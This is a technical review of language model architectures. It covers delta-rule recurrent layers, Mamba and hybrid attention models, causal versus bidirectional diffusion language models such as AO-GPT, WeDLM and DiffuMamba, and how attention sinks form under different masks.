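Many recent recurrent layers, including those in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, use the "delta rule". Suppose a text gives a shop's opening time as four o'clock and later corrects it to one o'clock, and both statements produce the same key, (1, 0). Linear attention adds the values, so a query for the opening time returns 5. A layer with the delta rule first looks up the old value, 4, subtracts it from the new value, 1, and adds the difference, −3, to what is stored. The query then returns 1.

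*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives the rule for Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5, as

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}.$$

The number $\alpha_t$ lets the whole state decay, and $\beta_t$ controls the strength of the correction. The opening-time example assumes that both are 1 and that the key has length 1. Gated DeltaNet has one decay coefficient per head, while Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has one for each row of the state, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses KDA. That model's developers chose KDA after experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which it lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

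The delta rule falls outside both Dao and Gu's duality and Rochau's broader version. Rochau requires that a single change of coordinates make all the transition matrices diagonal, which is possible only if each can be made diagonal and any two give the same product in either order. Mamba's transitions meet this requirement. With the delta rule, the order of erasures can change the result. Erasing along the key (1, 0) and then along (0.6, 0.8) turns a state of (4, 2) into (−0.96, 0.72), while erasing in the opposite order gives (0, −1.2). Rochau lists DeltaNet and RWKV-7, a recent member of the RWKV family, among the designs that fail the requirement, except in degenerate cases. The same argument applies to Gated DeltaNet, which has the same kind of erasing step.

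The delta rule still has a matrix form, with a number for the influence of each earlier token on each later one. But that number no longer splits into a decay factor and a match between the later token's query and the earlier token's key, because it also depends on how the keys of the tokens in between have changed the state.

This loss of simplicity lets the layers imitate more kinds of processes. When transitions commute, their combined effect on the old state does not depend on the order of the tokens. That makes it harder to track a ball hidden under one of three cups as the cups are swapped, because the order of the swaps matters. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) reviews the theory and reports that stacks of diagonal layers can imitate only a limited class of such step-by-step processes. Layers that combine a diagonal matrix with a low-rank one, as the delta rule does, can imitate any process with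 a finite number of states if the model has enough layers.

*Mamba-3* (2026) keeps diagonal transitions but makes them complex numbers, which can rotate the state as well as shrink it. In Mamba-2 the factor $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the old state never changes sign. Rotating the state by half a turn flips its sign, which is enough to record whether someone has pressed a light switch an odd or even number of times. Mamba-3 also combines the current input with the previous one when it updates the state. In an optional version, each state receives and returns several channels at once. This version trains more slowly but predicts text better.

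Other designs from 2026 adjust smaller parts. In Gated DeltaNet, $\beta_t$ sets both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the two, which raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 52.1 to 53.1 in purely recurrent models. But better memory on artificial tests doesn't always lead to better language modelling. Rochau's designs beat all three Mambas on the hardest of his recall tasks, but in language models with about 500 million parameters, trained once each, Mamba-3 had the lowest loss.

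### Hybrid models

Most large models with recurrent layers also keep some softmax attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that its models rely mainly on Mamba-2 and contain only a few attention layers because attention layers have to read a growing cache for each new token.

Dao and Gu tested how many attention layers are enough. In a 48-layer model with 350 million parameters, perplexity fell from 8.60 with no attention layers to 8.26 with six, then rose to 8.50 with 24. A transformer scored 8.68. At 2.7 billion parameters, replacing six of Mamba-2's 64 layers with attention lowered its perplexity from 6.09 to 5.95. They suspect that the recurrent layers do most of the general processing and the attention layers look up particular earlier tokens, but these scores aren't enough to confirm this.

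Published shares of attention layers are hard to compare because developers count layers differently. NVIDIA counts feed-forward layers separately, so *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model with 62 layers, of which six, or about 10 per cent, are attention. Another 28 are feed-forward layers, which don't move information between positions. Attention makes up six of the 34 layers that do, or 18 per cent.

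The table compares only sequence mixers. The count for Nemotron 3 Nano comes from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which examined the model independently. The counts for Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Recurrent layers | Full-attention layers | Attention's share of mixers |
|---|---|---|---|
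| Nemotron Nano 2 (12B) | 28 Mamba-2 | 6 | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 Gated DeltaNet in every 4 | 1 in every 4 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 | 26% |

Kimi Linear's ratio is not exactly 3 to 1 because it has an extra attention layer at the end. Its attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which caches one compressed vector per token and expands it into keys and values when needed. The attention weights still come from a softmax. NVIDIA has used the hybrid design for much larger models, up to the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

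A hybrid therefore has two kinds of memory. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) tries to transfer an already processed prompt from one model to another, and has to handle the two separately. For the attention layers, it translates an entry for every token. For a recurrent layer, it can copy the final state with a fixed correction for each head, which takes the same time regardless of prompt length.

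*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on training, gives a rough measure of how much Qwen3.5 relies on each kind of layer. Removing the recurrent layers multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the attention layers. Either change ruins the model, and because it has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, the larger figure doesn't show that an individual recurrent layer matters more than an attention layer.

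### Which of these models are transformers?

One answer is that softmax attention defines the transformer. Under this definition, pure Mamba models and models that use only linear attention are not transformers. NVIDIA's phrase "hybrid Mamba-Transformer" follows this usage, since it implies that Mamba is not itself a transformer. The grid of generation methods and sequence mixers uses the same definition.

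Another answer applies the name "transformer" to any stack of layers that compares queries with keys to combine values. Afzal and colleagues call models with linear attention "linear transformers" throughout, including some with decay. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* calls Gated DeltaNet a variant of the linear transformer, "based on the Mamba 2 architecture". If one accepts both this definition and the duality, it is difficult to exclude Mamba-2. The name is used even more broadly in InfoMamba's full title, which describes an "attention-free hybrid Mamba-Transformer model", so "transformer" there can't refer to any kind of attention.

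A third view is that there is no sharp boundary. Dao and Gu describe the key-value cache as a state that grows with the text because attention doesn't compress its history, and Mongaras and Larson describe softmax attention as an infinite sum of recurrences. On this view, models differ in how much they store and how they compress it. Some transformers also limit their memory. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), OLMo3 has three layers that attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens for every layer with full attention. The windowed layers have a cache of limited size, but OLMo3 is still a transformer. These layers differ from Mamba because they store recent tokens separately and drop older ones completely, whereas Mamba's recurrent state blends tokens together.

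For analysing a model through its attention, what the model is called matters less than which weights each layer has. The strict definition is useful here as a warning that some layers may have no softmax weights. *TokenGate* (2026) speeds up the reading of long prompts by discarding unimportant tokens, partly by adjusting attention scores. It cannot make this adjustment in the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, which have no softmax weights. In the 2-billion-parameter version, an ordinary attention map can cover only six of the 24 layers.

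The broader definition suggests computing the matrix $M$ for the other 18 and treating its entries as attention weights. Researchers have drawn attention maps this way for Mamba. The entries accurately describe what the mixer computes, and setting one of them to zero removes exactly one token's direct contribution to one later position. In the three-input example, setting the lower left entry to zero lowers the third output from 3 to 2 and leaves the second output unchanged. Clearing the state after the first input would change both. However, the entries can be negative and have no fixed total, so an entry of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the information came from that token. With the delta rule, an entry can also depend on tokens other than those in its row and column positions.

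Even if the difference is only one of degree, the duality doesn't establish that more findings about transformers will hold in models with larger states. It shows that two formulas describe the same set of possible functions, but a recurrent model may still learn a different solution from a softmax model. Dao and Gu leave open whether interpretability methods transfer to state-space models. In his survey of attention methods, Aditya Singh rates Mamba lower for interpretability than some of its rivals, but he notes that his ratings mostly reflect which tools and theories exist for each design. Mamba's lower rating may mean only that few people have studied it.

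In a hybrid, a researcher who traces information through attention alone can stop at the wrong token. Suppose an attention layer in Qwen3.5 takes most of its input from the twentieth token. Three earlier recurrent layers may have moved information from the fifth token to the twentieth, so the attention layer could be using information from the fifth. The attention maps would not show that earlier move. Information also moves this way in an ordinary transformer, but there the attention maps of the lower layers show it.

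## Experiments that change the mask, the order or the mixer separately

LLaDA differs from a GPT-style model in several ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Several research groups have changed fewer things at a time, for example by training transformers that denoise text under a causal mask or diffusion models with no attention layers.

### Any-order prediction under a causal mask

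AO-GPT is a GPT-2-style transformer that keeps its causal mask but learns to predict tokens in any order. Xue, Xie and colleagues built it in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) to compare diffusion with ordinary next-token training in the same kind of network. They could do this because any-order models and masked diffusion models minimize the same loss.

During training, the program might shuffle "Rain fell all night" into "night, Rain, all, fell" and feed the words to the network in that order, each labelled with its original position. The causal mask applies to the shuffled sequence, so "all" can attend to "night" and "Rain" but not to "fell".

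An ordinary GPT model always predicts the next word of the text. In a shuffled sequence, the next word can come from anywhere in the text, so the network must also be given the position to predict. σ-GPT, an earlier any-order model, adds this target position to the input. AO-GPT uses it in every layer to adjust the step that rescales the vectors. Xue and colleagues reason that a gap's position strongly limits which words fit. In "She put the ▢ in the ▢", a movable object fits the first gap and a container fits the second.

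They also averaged the network's weights over many training updates and presented one text in ten from left to right. With all these changes, a model with 350 million parameters had an any-order perplexity of 33.73 on WikiText2, compared with 43.28 for σ-GPT.

### Left to right is easier to learn

Xue and colleagues trained two networks of the same size and design on the same web pages, and the any-order model learned much more slowly at first than the left-to-right one. To test whether this was because it had to learn many orders or because most of those orders were hard, they trained another model on a single fixed random order. It also learned much more slowly than the left-to-right model. They trained a further model on a milder shuffle, which kept blocks of four tokens in sequence but always put the tokens within each block in the order first, third, fourth, second. This model learned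 faster than the one with the fixed random order but more slowly than the left-to-right one.

These runs used the same mask and network, and each model had only one order to learn. The chain rule gives every order the same lowest possible loss. The difference in speed must therefore come from the order itself, which makes this the paper's clearest test of order.

The effect of mixing in some left-to-right text is less clear. In one experiment, making 10 per cent of the examples left-to-right greatly improved left-to-right prediction and slightly improved any-order prediction. In another, any-order prediction got worse as the percentage of left-to-right text increased. Both results could be right if a small amount helps but a larger amount hurts, though the paper doesn't establish this.

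AO-GPT can also predict from left to right, like an ordinary GPT model. At 350 million parameters, it had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on four of five test sets, though GPT-2 was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 had lower perplexity on the fifth, LAMBADA (35.66, compared with 42.44), which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word.

### The cost of the causal mask

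Bidirectional diffusion models predict text in random orders better than AO-GPT does. Ou and colleagues created one such model by removing the masking rate from SEDD's inputs. At 350 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 29.96 on WikiText2, compared with 33.73 for AO-GPT.

Xue and colleagues suspected that AO-GPT has a harder task because its predictions depend on the order in which it reads the visible words. If "Rain" and "night" are visible, a bidirectional network makes one prediction for the second word. AO-GPT can make one prediction after reading "Rain, night" and a different one after "night, Rain", because only the word read later can attend to the other.

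For a text of $n$ tokens, a bidirectional network has to learn $n\,2^{n-1}$ different predictions, while a causal one has to learn

$$n!\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i!}\approx e\cdot n!.$$

With four tokens, the numbers are 32 and 64. With ten, they are 5,120 and about 9.9 million.

To test the explanation, the researchers shuffled the visible words in 64 ways and averaged AO-GPT's predictions. This lowered its perplexity on WikiText2 from 33.73 to 30.16, almost closing the gap with the bidirectional model. In the 125-million-parameter version, perplexity fell from 46.33 to 42.24, but the bidirectional model's was 38.26, so about half of the gap remained. Reading order therefore explains much of the higher perplexity under the causal mask, though not always all of it. The models also differed in more than the mask, since AO-GPT's training included some left-to-right text and the bidirectional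 model's did not.

Averaging over many shuffles would be too slow for normal use. Without averaging, the causal mask makes generation much faster, because the program can choose an order in advance and store the keys and values of each word it has filled in. It can still fill several gaps at once if an extra attention rule hides the new words from one another. AO-GPT generated texts of 1,024 tokens about 25 times as fast as SEDD.

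The speed came with a loss of quality under plain sampling. Measured with GPT-2 Large, AO-GPT's text had a perplexity of 136.4 and SEDD's had 81.6 (lower is better). When both samplers favoured likely words more strongly, the scores were 4.6 and 5.1. This doesn't establish equal quality, because repetitive text also gets low perplexity.

### Denoising with ordinary causal attention

AO-GPT is small, and its input contains no mask tokens. *WeDLM* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, fills in masked tokens using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and still uses a causal attention mask. It is based on the observation that a masked position only needs to attend to the known tokens, and that reordering the input makes this possible.

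Take "Rain ▢ ▢ night". Under an ordinary causal mask, neither gap could attend to "night". WeDLM moves all the known words to the front and keeps their original position labels:

| Place in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Rain | night | ▢ | ▢ |
| Position label | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Both gaps can now attend to "Rain" and "night". The network computes attention scores from the position labels, so it still treats "night" as the fourth word.

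The result differs from bidirectional attention because "rain" still can't attend to "night", and the gap at position 2 can't attend to the gap at position 3. Liu and colleagues claim that reordering gives each gap the context it needs, but explicitly do not claim that it is equivalent to bidirectional attention. They use experiments to test whether this is enough.

WeDLM starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B and is trained on another 100 billion tokens, in blocks of 32. A gap can attend to all the text before its block and to the known words within the block, but not to any text after the block. This restriction does no harm when the model writes an answer from left to right, since there is no later text yet. It could matter when filling a gap in the middle of a finished document.

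Across ten benchmarks, the base version of WeDLM-7B averaged 70.84. Qwen2.5-7B, its starting point, averaged 67.21, and Dream, which started from the same weights but uses bidirectional attention, averaged 56.91. All the diffusion models filled in one token per step in these tests. The results show that a transformer can learn to denoise well without bidirectional attention. The gap between WeDLM and Dream doesn't isolate the mask's effect, though, because their training data differed and WeDLM also kept training on next-token prediction.

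Liu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison that changed only the attention within each block, from causal to bidirectional. The causal version had the higher average, but Qwen had already been trained with a causal mask, which gave that version an advantage. The comparison between AO-GPT and bidirectional models trained from scratch favoured bidirectional attention. The better mask for denoising may therefore depend on whether the developer starts from an autoregressive model.

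The size of that model matters too. Conversion lowered the average score by 3.9 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.6 points for one with 1.5 billion, but raised it by 3.6 points for the 7-billion model.

WeDLM and Qwen are a useful pair for interpretability. If a researcher finds a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B but not in WeDLM-7B, bidirectional attention cannot be the cause, because neither model uses it.

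### How causal denoising saves computation

Liu and colleagues measure wasted work by dividing the number of tokens in the answer by the number of token positions the network processes while writing it:

$$p_{\text{cache}}=\frac{N_{\text{gen}}}{N_{\text{fwd}}}.$$

The value is 1 for an autoregressive model with a cache and 1/256 for LLaDA in the earlier example, where it writes a 512-token answer in 256 steps.

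WeDLM fills gaps within a short window. Once the leftmost gaps are full, the program stores their keys and values and adds the same number of new gaps on the right. Block diffusion, by contrast, has to finish a whole block before moving on. Filling gaps near the left end first saves the most computation, so the sampler gives them a bonus.

Making this bonus five times stronger raised accuracy by 2.6 points and reduced speed by only 3 per cent. The weights and the mask stayed the same, so an order closer to left to right helped here even in a model trained to denoise.

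On GSM8K, the chat version of WeDLM-8B ran almost twice as fast as Qwen3-8B while answering 92.3 per cent of the problems correctly. When it ran about three times as fast as Qwen, WeDLM's accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. The speedup also depends on how predictable the text is. WeDLM generated 1,673 tokens per second when counting to 200, but only 198 when explaining quantum physics.

### Causal attention with a second path for later words

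Other diffusion models use a causal mask without moving the known words forward, which means that a gap cannot use any word to its right. In information theory, the loss for a token $x_i$ is

$$\Delta_i=H(x_i\mid \text{left})-H(x_i\mid \text{left},\text{right}),$$

where $H$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the token and "left" and "right" are the known words on each side. In the earlier list of names, a model that cannot look to the right pays 3 bits for "Marie" even when "Curie" is already in place and makes the first name certain.

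In *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this information with a recurrence. They trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B with the same diffusion objective, each on 60 billion tokens. One used bidirectional attention, another used plain causal attention, and the third used causal attention plus Mamba layers that read from right to left.

After every few transformer layers, the combined version reverses the sequence, runs a Mamba layer over it and puts the output back in the original order. It then multiplies this output by a learned number that starts at zero and adds it to the residual stream. The model therefore starts training identical to the plain causal one and can gradually learn to use the later words.

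The combined version scored higher than the plain causal one on most benchmarks and higher than the bidirectional one on average. It also generated text 2.4 to 12.9 times as fast as the bidirectional version. All three started from Qwen's weights, which were trained with causal attention, so the bidirectional version again had to change more in training.

Chen and colleagues misleadingly list WeDLM among the models with no context from the right, but its reordering lets a gap attend to later known words in the same block. The plain causal version from Chen and colleagues shows what happens without such a reordering.

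### Comparisons that change the mask and the objective together

Some studies described as controlled comparisons of autoregressive and diffusion models still change more than one thing. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) trained one transformer of each kind on 50 million tokens of children's stories, with the same number of layers and hardware, and 20,000 updates each.

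Vicentino presents the generation method as the only variable, but also lists several other differences between the two models. The autoregressive model had a causal mask and predicted the next token. The diffusion model had bidirectional attention, restored masked tokens and received the masking rate as an extra input. It also had 162.7 million parameters, compared with 123.6 million for the autoregressive model.

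The autoregressive model reached its lowest validation loss after 14,000 updates and then began to overfit, improving on the training stories but getting worse on new ones. The diffusion model was still improving at the end of training, when each model had read enough tokens to go through the stories between six and seven times. Random masking might have kept the diffusion model from overfitting by giving it a different prediction task on each pass. Vicentino notes that the diffusion model's larger size could also explain the difference. Bidirectional attention is another possible explanation. One run of each model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

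Only 3.3 per cent of the autoregressive model's stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's. Vicentino attributes the difference to the order in which the models write, since the autoregressive model almost always began with "Once". But the diffusion sampler also used a repetition penalty and a higher starting temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. One of the diffusion model's published samples finishes one story and then starts another with "Once upon a time", so part of the variety may come from samples that start in the middle of a story.

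*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study with the same problem in its main comparison, but it includes a way to investigate the problem. The team trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on small collections of web text, repeating the same text up to 800 times. They set out to change only the order of prediction, but the diffusion models also had bidirectional attention.

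With 100 million tokens of text, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. After a single pass, with each kind of model at its recommended size, the autoregressive model's loss was much lower, at 7.07 compared with 10.65. According to the researchers' fitted curves, repeated text is almost as useful as new text for about four passes in autoregressive training and about 100 in diffusion training.

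Diffusion needs much more computation to match an autoregressive model as the amount of text grows. In the fitted scaling law, this computation is proportional to $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens in the training text, so doubling the text requires about 4.5 times as much computation. Diffusion therefore has an advantage mainly when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. In a larger test with 500 million tokens, the diffusion model scored higher on seven of nine benchmarks.

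These results alone can't show whether the diffusion models benefited from bidirectional attention or from training on many token orders. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore changed how they trained autoregressive models. Randomly removing attention weights or hiding input tokens did not help, but the validation loss fell as they raised the number of training orders from one to 16. With 16 orders, it came close to that of the diffusion models.

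This suggests that the advantage comes mainly from order rather than the mask. However, the evidence comes only from models with 278 million parameters, and 16 orders did not close the gap completely. The rest of the gap could come from the mask or from the many other orders that diffusion training includes.

The finding is compatible with AO-GPT, where many orders slowed learning. Xue and colleagues measured how fast a model learns, while Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their models until they had little left to gain from the same text. Training on many orders makes the task harder, but it also makes a small collection of text harder to memorize.

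### Replacing attention in a diffusion model

DiffuMamba changes the mixer and keeps the diffusion objective. Singh and colleagues compared it with a diffusion transformer and with their hybrid, using the same training text and masking procedure.

DiffuMamba adds the outputs of its forward and backward Mamba-2 layers without the correction for double counting that Afzal and colleagues made in linear attention. But the layers have separate weights, so training can adjust how much each contributes.

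Their main test measured perplexity on seven text collections that the models had not trained on. The table gives the averages, followed by the size of the models labelled 1.3B and the number of operations they require. An operation is one addition or multiplication.

| | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity, 0.5B models | 61.29 | 66.01 | 60.13 |
| Mean perplexity, 1.3B models | 55.43 | 55.13 | 51.18 |
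| Actual parameters, 1.3B models | 1.29 billion | 1.68 billion | 1.53 billion |
| Operations per token, text of 1,024 tokens | 2.58 billion | 3.21 billion | 2.93 billion |
| Operations per token, text of 8,192 tokens | 3.90 billion | 3.21 billion | 3.21 billion |

Pure Mamba was clearly worse than the transformer at the smaller size and about equal at the larger one, where the difference of 0.3 is too small to mean much. The hybrid's lead is more convincing because it beat the transformer on all seven collections. The paper also reports results for a 240-million-parameter size, but some of those scores are exact copies of others in the same table, so they are probably unreliable.

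The models with Mamba layers are also bigger. Singh and colleagues halved the width of these models' feed-forward layers to compensate, but the pure Mamba model still has 30 per cent more parameters than the transformer, and the hybrid has 18 per cent more. They argue that the extra parameters can't explain the better scores, because DiffuMamba needs fewer operations than the transformer on texts of 8,192 tokens. But they trained all the models on texts of 1,024 tokens, where DiffuMamba needs about 25 per cent more operations per token than the transformer and the hybrid about 14 per cent more. Some of the hybrid's advantage could therefore come from its size and the extra computation.

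A separate test at the 0.5B size suggests that a diffusion model needs only a few attention layers. Singh and colleagues varied the share of attention layers from none to all. On MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, every hybrid scored higher than both pure models, even the one with attention in only 7 per cent of its layers. The text's predictability, measured with GPT-2 Large, differed little between the models.

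### Speed and long texts

Mamba layers make denoising much faster on long texts because they avoid attention's quadratic growth in computation. Up to about 2,000 tokens, DiffuMamba and the transformer generated text at nearly the same speed. At 65,000 tokens, DiffuMamba produced 8.2 times as many tokens per second as the transformer, and the hybrid produced 4.3 times as many. These speeds were measured generating one text at a time, with an average of 16 tokens per denoising step.

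The advantage is smaller if the transformer also writes in blocks and stores its finished text. In that comparison, at 260,000 tokens, DiffuMamba was 2.3 times as fast as the transformer and the hybrid was 1.9 times as fast. When DiffuMamba writes in blocks, its forward recurrence carries its state from one block to the next, so finished text can influence later blocks without being processed again. The backward recurrence stays inside the current block.

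Singh and colleagues had not trained the models to write this way, and the quality of DiffuMamba's text depended heavily on the block size. Its 8,192-token texts had a perplexity of 52.77 under GPT-2 Large when written in blocks of 32 tokens, and 12.84 in blocks of 128.

The speed tests also used texts far longer than any in training. When the researchers doubled the length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the transformer's average perplexity on three collections rose from 32.20 to 56.57, while DiffuMamba's fell from 31.25 to 29.18. They attribute the transformer's rise to its position encoding, which has to handle positions that didn't occur in training, so the rise isn't necessarily due to a weakness of attention itself.

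Finding one fact in a long text was harder for all the models. The researchers hid a "magic word" in unrelated text and asked for it at the end. At 4,096 tokens, the hybrid found it 28 per cent of the time, DiffuMamba 14 per cent and the transformer 10 per cent. At 8,192 tokens, all three almost always failed. The measurements at 65,000 tokens therefore show how fast these models run, but not that they can write coherent text of that length.

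### Combinations untested at scale

A full test of mask and order would need four models trained on the same data, one for each combination of causal or bidirectional attention with left-to-right or any-order prediction. Xue and colleagues come closest, with three of the four. They don't train a bidirectional model that predicts from left to right, but they mention an earlier one, ENTP, as a hint that full attention may help even with left-to-right prediction. Such a model takes a lot of compute to train because it needs a separate pass for each prediction.

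The other unusual combinations exist, but most are small:

| Combination | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|
| Any-order prediction, causal attention, trained from scratch | 350 million parameters |
| Denoising, causal attention, converted from an autoregressive model | 8 billion |
| Denoising, causal attention plus right-to-left Mamba | 1.7 billion, plus the Mamba layers |
| Denoising, Mamba-2 in both directions | 1.7 billion |
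| Denoising, Mamba-2 in both directions with some attention | 1.5 billion |

The most informative missing experiment on the mask would train two diffusion transformers from scratch, each with several billion parameters, one causal and one bidirectional. This would avoid the main difficulty in interpreting the results for WeDLM and the models based on Qwen3-1.7B, which inherited weights that already suited a causal mask.

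For the mixer, the largest gap is the difference in size between DiffuMamba and the autoregressive hybrids, which have reached 550 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues also leave two smaller extensions to future work: training a Mamba diffusion model to write in blocks from the start, and trying different recurrent layers, which could include layers that use the delta rule.

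## Attention sinks under causal and bidirectional attention

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains. In GPT-style models it is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described the effect in 2023, and researchers have since found sinks in encoders, image models and diffusion language models. Because sinks occur under different masks and generation methods, they are useful for separating the effects of these properties. Softmax attention mostly explains why sinks exist, and the mask influences where they form. How much a model depends on its sinks is harder to trace to one cause.

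To find sinks, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, average the attention that each token receives:

$$\bar{A}_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $S$ is the number of positions. A token is a sink if its average exceeds the mean for the other tokens by more than a set threshold. The researchers apply this rule separately to each head, layer and denoising step. (They give the threshold as 3. An average of attention weights cannot exceed 1, so they presumably measured the weights on a larger scale than the formula implies.)

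### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Softmax weights add up to one, so every position has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant to it. Suppose that in "Rain fell all night", no token is relevant to one head at "night", so all four scores are 0, and that the tokens' values are the single numbers 0.1, 4, 2 and 6. Each token gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs about 3.0, an average of irrelevant values. If the score for "Rain" is 5 instead, "Rain" gets 98 per cent of the weight and the output falls to 0.18. A sink with a small value vector therefore lets a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

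In the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, attention sinks have shorter value vectors than other tokens. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 other tokens while the models solved mathematics and programming problems. In LLaDA, the sinks' value vectors had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for the other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79.

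A more direct test is to replace the softmax. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Xiao's group and by Xiangming Gu and colleagues in which sinks became weaker with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. Wu and colleagues explain this by another property of the softmax: it never gives an allowed connection a weight of exactly zero. A ReLU can, and its weights also don't have to add up to one unless the program rescales them. The result supports softmax as the cause but does not show which of the two properties matters more.

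Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. The head can then shrink its output without a sink. Zhang and colleagues note that such gates can suppress sinks, so sinks are not inevitable just because the attention weights must sum to 1. Sinks seem to form when a model benefits from leaving the residual stream nearly unchanged and has no simpler way to do it.

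Attention sinks can form without a causal mask or left-to-right generation. LLaDA uses neither and still has sinks. Its developers trained it from scratch, so the sinks cannot have come from an autoregressive model.

### The mask influences where the sink forms

Wu and colleagues trained small networks, made of attention layers and a final classifier, on an artificial task. Each input alternates eight items with their labels and ends with one more item. The network has to label this last item by finding its match among the eight. The match's position was random, so the training data did not favour any position. They then measured how often a token received more than 0.2 of another position's attention weight, using 10,000 inputs for each mask.

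Under a causal mask, the sink formed on the first token, even in a network without positional encodings. Under a prefix mask, the first $K$ tokens can attend to one another in both directions, and later tokens can attend to all of them. Sinks formed on all $K$ prefix tokens when $K$ was 2, 4 or 6. A sliding window limits each position to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The sink still tended to form on the first token of the text, more clearly with wider windows. Wu and colleagues report that Gu's group had observed similar patterns in language models.

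In each case, sinks formed on tokens whose information can reach every position, directly or through other tokens. Only the first token meets this condition under a causal mask, while all $K$ prefix tokens do under a prefix mask. With full bidirectional attention, every token meets it, so the mask doesn't single out any position. This agrees with Rulli and colleagues' finding that sinks in diffusion models also form in the middle of the text and near its end.

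### How GPT-2 builds its sink

The first token's vectors are also stable under a causal mask, because that token can attend only to itself. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced how the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, turns the first position into a sink.

GPT-2 adds a learned bias, $b_Q$, to every query. Part of the attention score for token $j$ is then

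$$\Delta_j=b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k),$$

where $x_j$ is the token's vector and $W_k$ is the matrix that computes its key. This part does not depend on which position is attending, so a large $\Delta_1$ draws attention to the first token from everywhere.

The large $\Delta_1$ comes from the first token's position. The first layer's feed-forward network transforms the learned vector for that position into a signal with three extremely large entries. In most later layers, the query bias and key matrix respond strongly to those three entries.

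Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token, in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
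| Exchange the transformed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Exchange the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Disable the three large entries in the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Disable three random entries instead | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, erasing the first word made almost no difference to the attention sink, but changing that word's position nearly removed the sink. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position rather than on the word itself.

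The same circuit cannot explain all sinks. Many models have no query bias but still form strong sinks, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks or without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks in different ways, so a remedy that disables one component may fail in other models. They did not trace the circuits in those other models, which could use different components to implement similar mechanisms. Even in GPT-2, disabling the query bias left almost half of the sink's weight, so other components must contribute.

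### Sinks that move during denoising

In LLaDA and Dream, sinks often change position between denoising steps. Rulli and colleagues call these "moving sinks". A sink in LLaDA typically stays in place for several steps and then disappears, but one appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. The deeper layers usually have only one or two sinks. In some heads there, masked positions mostly attend to one sink token and filled positions to another.

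LLaDA's attention sinks tend to form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-text tokens. Dream's sinks depend more on position. Especially in the early layers, they often start at the rightmost masked token and move left as the model fills in the text, regardless of what the tokens are.

Rulli and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from Dream's initialization. If Qwen2.5-7B, the causal model that Dream started from, identified its sink by position, as GPT-2 does, Dream may have kept doing so after its attention became bidirectional. This is plausible but untested, and it does not explain why Dream's sinks start at the right when an autoregressive model's sink is at the left. Dream also differs from LLaDA in its training data, its shifted predictions and the order in which it fills in masks. In these experiments, LLaDA generated blocks from left to right, which could itself explain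 why its sinks tended to move right, while Dream could fill any position.

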